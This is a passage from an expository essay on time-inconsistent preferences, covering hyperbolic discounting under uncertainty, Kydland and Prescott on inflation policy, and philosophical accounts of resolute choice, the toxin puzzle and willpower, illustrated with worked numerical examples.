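In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty of this kind can produce exactly hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κt), if the agent's beliefs about the risk have a suitable spread. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that this predicts the opposite of the preference reversals researchers sometimes use it to explain, because the longer a reward has survived, the more willing the agent should be to wait. They trace the confusion to the use of "hyperbolic discounting" for both violations of stationarity and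 changes of mind.

Human mortality fits this explanation less well than doubtful promises do. The yearly risk of death rises with age after childhood, which by itself would make people discount the distant future more steeply. Halevy shows that people unsure of their own frailty may still expect their risk to fall as they survive, if they learn quickly enough. In one version of the model, their initial estimate of the yearly risk must exceed the rate at which mortality grows with age. If mortality grows by 9 per cent a year, they would have to start by estimating their yearly risk of death at more than 9 per cent, which is far too pessimistic for a healthy young adult.

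Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation of switches towards the earlier reward is based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a bird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe in two steps at the latest, while the blackberries are worth 13 and will be ripe in three. Seen from the start, each bush has a 30 per cent chance of ripening at each step before its latest date, and at every step there is an even chance that crows will eat the fruit first.

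At the start, the blackberries are worth 3.58 and the raspberries 3.25. If neither has ripened after one step and the crows have not come, the blackberries are worth 4.64 and the raspberries 5, so the bird switches to the raspberries. Part of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen very early, which is now gone. The raspberries did not ripen early either, but this matters less because they are now due at the next step. The bird switches in response to information, and it could have planned to do so from the start.

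Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have built this tendency into animals' and people's urges. If the urge to switch persists even when everyone knows exactly when the rewards will arrive, it no longer responds to any information and produces a real inconsistency.

### Not knowing the right discount rate

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same averaging to discount rates. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, summarise his result that a planner who is unsure which constant rate is right, and averages the resulting weights, should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate. If 1, 2 and 3 per cent are equally likely, the average weight falls by 2 per cent a year at first, by about 1.4 per cent after a century, and eventually by 1 per cent. This happens because the higher rates make distant rewards almost worthless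 and so contribute very little to the average.

Anchugina and colleagues note that the same formula covers unknown risks, unknown discount rates and groups of people with different rates. But Halevy cites Omar Azfar's observation that an unknown discount rate, unlike an unknown risk, leads to time-inconsistent choices. Suppose a planner is unsure whether a rate of 1 per cent or 3 per cent is ethically right. Reaching the year 2100 gives the planner no evidence for either rate. If the planner is still equally unsure then and averages again from that date, the new plan will discount the following decades more steeply than the original plan did.

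The planner could avoid this by keeping the original weights for each calendar year, just as a group can avoid it by counting lives from a fixed date. But a later planner with the same doubts might reasonably ask why the earlier starting date should have special authority.

### A policy that works by being expected

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how time inconsistency can arise without discounting. A policymaker may announce the best policy, keep the same aims, and still find that the policy is no longer best once other people have acted on it.

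Their best-known case is inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and unemployment falls for a while. In a simple numerical version, the policymaker loses π² when inflation is π per cent and gains 4 for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds expectations.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Value to the policymaker |
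|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 2% | 4 |
| 2% | 2% | −4 |
| 2% | 0% | −8 |

The policymaker would like to announce zero inflation and be believed. But once people have agreed their wages on that basis, inflation of 2 per cent is worth 4 to the policymaker and keeping the promise is worth 0. People who understand this will expect 2 per cent from the start. The policymaker then does best to deliver it, because zero inflation would raise unemployment. The result is worth −4, whereas a policymaker who could not break the promise would have got 0.

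Economists call the announced policy time-inconsistent, even though the policymaker ranks the four outcomes in the same way before and after the wage agreements. Before the agreements, a binding promise of zero inflation would have changed expected inflation as well as actual inflation. Afterwards, the policymaker can change only actual inflation. Similarly, someone may book a holiday partly for the pleasure of looking forward to it, but by the day of departure that pleasure is over and no longer gives them a reason to go.

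A government that refuses to negotiate with kidnappers faces the same difficulty. The policy is meant to discourage kidnapping, but once someone has taken a hostage, paying may save a life. Kydland and Prescott proposed binding policymakers by rules instead of leaving each decision to their judgement. Many economists favour independent central banks for a similar reason, since a bank shielded from political pressure has less to gain from surprise inflation.

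Reputation can sometimes replace a rule, and then the discount factor matters again. Suppose that after one broken promise people expect 2 per cent inflation forever. A policymaker who breaks the promise gets 4 now and −4 in every later period, while one who keeps it gets 0 throughout. With discount factor γ, the later losses have a present value of 4γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the immediate gain of 4 only if γ is above 1/2. A policymaker with a lower discount factor will break the promise, so people will not believe it.

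## Whether a rational agent can keep to a plan it no longer prefers

Someone who plans to save for retirement has usually made no promise to anyone else, so she doesn't risk her reputation by abandoning the plan, as a government may when it breaks a promise on inflation. Suppose an employee has 30 paydays left before she retires. On each one she can buy a treat worth 5 or save the money, which will be worth 8 to her in retirement. She has present bias with β = 1/2, meaning she halves the value of anything in the future, and doesn't otherwise discount. Before a payday she values the treat at 2.5 and the saving at 4, so she plans to save. On the payday she values the treat at 5 and the saving still at 4, so she buys the treat.

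| What she does | Value to her on the first payday |
|---|---|
| Spends this time and saves on the other 29 paydays | 121 |
| Saves on all 30 paydays | 120 |
| Spends on all 30 paydays | 77.5 |

A naive saver aims for 121 every time and ends up with no savings. A sophisticated one expects to spend on every later payday whatever she does now, so she spends too. She could avoid this by precommitting. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of joining a workplace scheme that penalizes withdrawals. Some philosophers think she could rationally save without such a scheme, just because she had planned to.

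### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen uses the term "resolute choice" for keeping to a plan one no longer prefers. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates it with a coffee break. At the start, a viewer would most like to watch one episode of a television show. Their second choice is to watch none, and their last is to watch two, because then their work would not get done. But after one episode, the viewer prefers to watch another.

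McClennen proposed three conditions on planning, which Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out:

- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent still accepts the rest of its plan when the time comes to carry it out.
- **Coincidence:** the agent plans for the same outcome whether it can settle everything in one choice or must choose in stages.
- **Separability:** at each stage, the agent judges the remaining options as if it were facing them for the first time.

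The viewer can't satisfy all three.

| Viewer | Condition given up | Episodes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Coincidence | 0 |
| Resolute | Separability | 1 |

McClennen gives a practical argument for giving up separability. Even when tempted, the viewer prefers one episode to none, and so at every moment ranks the result of resolve above the result of sophistication. McClennen defends resolve only where the agent's ranking is this consistent. The saver's is, because on every payday she values a lifetime of saving at 120 and a lifetime of spending at 77.5 or less.

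Verbeek doubts that good results can show whether keeping to the plan is rational. After one episode, the viewer prefers watching two to stopping at one, so calling one episode the best outcome already favors the earlier self's preference. David Velleman objects more generally that adopting a theory of rational choice because it brings good results assumes that good results are the right test for such a theory. Verbeek doesn't fully accept this, but concludes that the right way to plan depends on the details of the case.

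### Judging ways of deliberating

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with two farmers who would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crop ripens a week before the other's, and after the harvest he will retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet his neighbours again. Once he has received help, returning it would mean extra work for no benefit. The other farmer knows this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. The first farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance would persuade his neighbour. But he can't sincerely promise to do something he expects to have decisive reason not to do.

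Gauthier concludes that we should assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts. The best way is the one that makes the agent's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens as well as the acts it recommends. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would have better consequences from then on. Under Gauthier's rule, an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves the agent better off than having made no commitment, so the first farmer returns the help.

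The rule releases people from commitments that turn out badly. If someone threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane and the threat fails, carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made the threat, so they should drop it. But this exemption can make an assurance worthless. Suppose a shared harvest has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The shared harvest is worth 6.4 on average, so it is worthwhile for him to give an assurance, but the rule would release him from it in the bad case. In Gauthier's example, this lowers the value of helping from 10 to 8 for the second farmer, who does better by not helping and getting 9. Gauthier's solution is to let agents commit to general policies and judge each policy as a whole.

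Thoma shows how the rule applies to temptation if a resolution replaces the assurance. On the first payday, the saver compares the value of keeping her resolution (120) with the value of never having resolved to save (77.5). Keeping it is worth more, so she saves.

### Plans and regret

Michael Bratman gives existing plans a more limited role. His *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) discusses someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When the second glass arrives, they would rather drink it just this once.

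People could not organise their lives or cooperate with others if they reconsidered every plan whenever they felt like it. Bratman therefore thinks there is a presumption in favour of an existing plan, even when someone does reconsider it. Normally a present preference for something else overrides this presumption, because following a plan regardless would be "policy worship". But the drinker knows that they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Planners normally care how they will see things later, so the expected regret can prevent the present preference from overriding the plan.

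Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) states Bratman's no-regret condition in two parts. The person will be glad at the end if they keep to the plan, and will regret it if they don't. The saver's plan meets both if, once retired, she is glad of her savings and regrets any payday on which she spent the money instead.

Bratman also argues that some attitudes have a better claim than others to represent where a person stands. The one-glass policy connects the drinker's thoughts and actions over many evenings, while the wish for a second glass concerns only the present. The policy may therefore count for more in determining what it is rational for the drinker to do now.

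Hindsight has biases too, and Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided. Holton gives a counterexample in which the condition rules out too much. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and commits himself to whichever of them he is with. He clearly ought to choose one and keep to it. But his plan to do so fails the condition whatever his temperament, because he won't regret breaking it if he is contented by nature, and he won't be glad that he kept it if he is discontented.

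### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which making a plan brings a benefit but carrying it out only does harm. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money. The contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a penalty for not drinking.

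Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, when you would drink the toxin, drinking it can't affect the payment, so you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Because you know this in advance, you will struggle to intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

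Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin, because you will be ill but a million dollars richer, which is better than if you had made no commitment. In reply to those who find this mad, he imagines someone tied to a couch overnight, with a tube that will release the toxin into their mouth in the morning. If it would be rational to accept this to win the money, he argues, deciding to drink is better still, because it avoids the uncomfortable night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". That may be true, but it doesn't give a reason to drink to someone who already has the money and is free not to.

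McClennen also thinks that drinking is rational. The plan passes his test because at every moment you prefer the money with the illness to having neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that resisting some temptations is rational, but not that drinking the toxin is. Two differences between the cases help to explain this. Saving produces the retirement income, whereas drinking produces only the illness. The saver also prefers saving both before and after each payday, and only briefly prefers the treat, while in the toxin case nobody ever wants to drink for its own sake.

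Bratman's condition separates the two cases. If you drink, you will spend the evening ill and wish you hadn't, and if you don't, you will have nothing to regret. The plan to drink therefore fails both parts of the condition. Bratman also holds that people shouldn't form an intention they believe they ought to abandon when the time comes, so his planner can't rationally intend to drink and doesn't get the million.

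This result depends on what you compare at the end. If you take the money as settled and consider only the drinking, it was a bad idea. If you compare the whole plan with never having made it, you are glad you made it, and the condition supports drinking. Gauthier uses the second comparison. Bratman's condition therefore gives the verdict most people want only if the agent judges the act separately from the benefit of having intended it.

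### Bundling choices together

In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of willpower, people resist temptation by treating one choice as part of a series, which doesn't require them to act against their present preference. Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and can take 5 now or 9 one step later, and the same choice recurs every five steps.

| When the choice arises | Present value of taking the 5 | Present value of waiting for the 9 |
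|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 4.5 |
| In five steps | 0.833 | 1.286 |
| In ten steps | 0.455 | 0.750 |
| All three together | 6.29 | 6.54 |

The agent takes the 5 if it considers only the present choice, but waits if it decides all three choices together, because it already prefers to wait in the two later ones. Deciding two together is not quite enough, since taking the 5 both times is worth 5.83 and waiting both times is worth 5.79.

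Bundling identical choices never changes what an exponential discounter does. The agent values a choice five steps away by multiplying both options' present values by γ⁵, so it prefers the same option every time. With γ = 0.5, taking the 5 is better both in a single choice (5 versus 4.5) and in a bundle of three (5.16 versus 4.65).

But the hyperbolic agent would do better still by taking the 5 now and waiting on the other two occasions, which is worth 7.04. Bundling works only if the agent believes it can't do this. Holton states this belief as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out later, and if I don't hold out now, I won't later.

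This belief might rest on what the present choice reveals about the agent. Holton compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it expected you to take that box and leave another containing $1,000. Taking only the first box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause the money to be there. Similarly, resisting temptation now may be a sign of strong will without making later restraint any more likely.

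Holton also considers people who try to produce a favourable sign, such as those who keep a hand in cold water longer because this indicates a strong heart. Their effort makes the sign less reliable. He suggests that resisting temptation is different, because someone who refrains from smoking to see themselves as able to refrain really is refraining. This removes the worry about false signs, but it doesn't show that today's choice affects tomorrow's.

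The present choice could affect later ones if the later self looks back at what the agent has done. After a lapse, the later self may expect more lapses and see no point in holding out. In the example, taking the 5 gains 0.5 now, while waiting on both later occasions is worth about 0.75 more than giving in on both. So the agent should wait only if taking the 5 would reduce the chance of later restraint by more than about 67 percentage points. With ten later choices instead of two, a reduction of about 29 points would be enough to justify waiting.

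The series also needs to be long. At the second of the three choices, only two remain, and the agent prefers the 5 again. An agent that foresees this can't believe its first choice settles the rest. Bundling is therefore more credible for habits with no obvious end, such as smoking, than for a fixed number of paydays. On the last payday, the saver has no later choices to bundle with this one and will buy the treat. If she knows this, the same reasoning applies to each earlier payday, back to the first.

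### Stopping in good time

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans and resolve matter as much as these accounts suggest. Their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is writing a book. No single moment of work is essential, and at many moments the writer would rather do something else, but a writer who always did so would never finish. On their view, such a goal permits the writer to work even when something else would be better at that moment. To be rational, the writer must use this permission often enough.

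Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web must stop while there is still time to finish it, even though one more second of surfing never makes the difference. If they stop in time, they are just as rational whether or not they planned when to stop. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum takes the general view that actions should have the main role in a theory of practical rationality, and intentions a far more modest one.

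If the employee's goal is a decent retirement, she need not save on any particular payday, as long as she saves often enough. A plan like this is more realistic than one without exceptions. The same reasoning doesn't support drinking the toxin, because drinking serves no continuing goal.

Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* (2024) describes a kind of temptation that fits this account well. A writer decides to finish a section by noon, then spends the morning fetching coffee, answering emails and tidying the bibliography. Each activity seems compatible with the decision, which the writer never abandons, but the section doesn't get written. A firm resolve not to change one's mind doesn't help here. Expected regret doesn't help either, because the writer expects to finish.

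Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is less helpful to an employee who asks why she should save today. If her goal is vague, there may be no payday on which she must start saving, so she can fail overall without making an identifiable mistake on any one day. And if each contribution only adds 8 to her retirement, as in the original example, she has no separate goal of a decent retirement to justify saving when she prefers to spend.

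### Does the later self have a reason?

The main objection to keeping the plan is that an agent needs to have a reason to do so when it acts. Hinchman (2017) asks whether an agent's perspective at the time of action shouldn't determine what is rational for it then. On payday, the employee prefers the treat. Her plan reflects what she preferred earlier, and it is not obvious why that should matter now.

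Thoma argues that this objection defeats Gauthier's argument in cases of temptation, even if the argument works for the farmers. The farmers' preferences stay the same and so provide a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating, but the saver's standard changes with her preferences. Judged by her preferences on payday, the best way of deliberating is to keep every resolution except that day's, which gives her 121 instead of 120.

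In 1997 Gauthier suggested that a tempted person should follow the preferences they still have about similar choices in the future. The saver still wants to save on all her later paydays. Thoma replies that this wish is compatible with making one exception today, and that instrumental rationality does not require her to treat similar cases alike.

McClennen's comparison with cooperation has a similar weakness. If the earlier and later selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the plan. Thoma imagines a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. Returning the favour might be kind, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't. If the selves are instead one person, that person has changed their mind. A farmer who promised to help a neighbour has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour no longer wants it.

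Gauthier argues that if reasons simply change in strength over time, a rational person who knows that the reason against following through will be stronger later can't sincerely commit now, and so loses the benefits of commitment. This is a real disadvantage of that view, but it doesn't give the later self a reason to follow through.

Holton replies that a resolute person need not reconsider their plan. Schwenkler describes Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to go running every morning. If Homer reconsidered in his warm bed, he might reasonably decide to stay there, but it can be rational for him to get up without reconsidering. Schwenkler objects that Homer can't sensibly refuse ever to reconsider, since he may be ill or injured, and he can't list every good exception in advance. He must therefore judge whether today is an exception, and temptation can influence that judgment. Hinchman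 instead proposes that a person who forms an intention expects their later self to be "swept along" by the story through which it understands itself.

A simpler reply is that the tempted person's preference may not reflect what they care about. Thoma argues that if the saver's underlying concerns favour saving even on payday, she has an ordinary reason to save and doesn't need a special theory of resolve. If her concerns really change each time, the arguments for resolve fail. We can't tell from present bias alone which is true. The earlier preference isn't always the more genuine one, either. Thoma cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who decides to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour, when her new preference may better reflect what she cares about.

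Thoma allows one special case in which resolve may still be useful. A person's underlying concerns may allow more than one ranking, so that stopping after one episode and watching a second are both reasonable. Switching between the rankings could leave the viewer with no episodes, which is worse than one episode according to either ranking, so the viewer has a reason to keep to one ranking. Andreou takes a similarly limited view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing that rationality favours earlier intentions only when people need to keep to them to avoid defeating their own aims.
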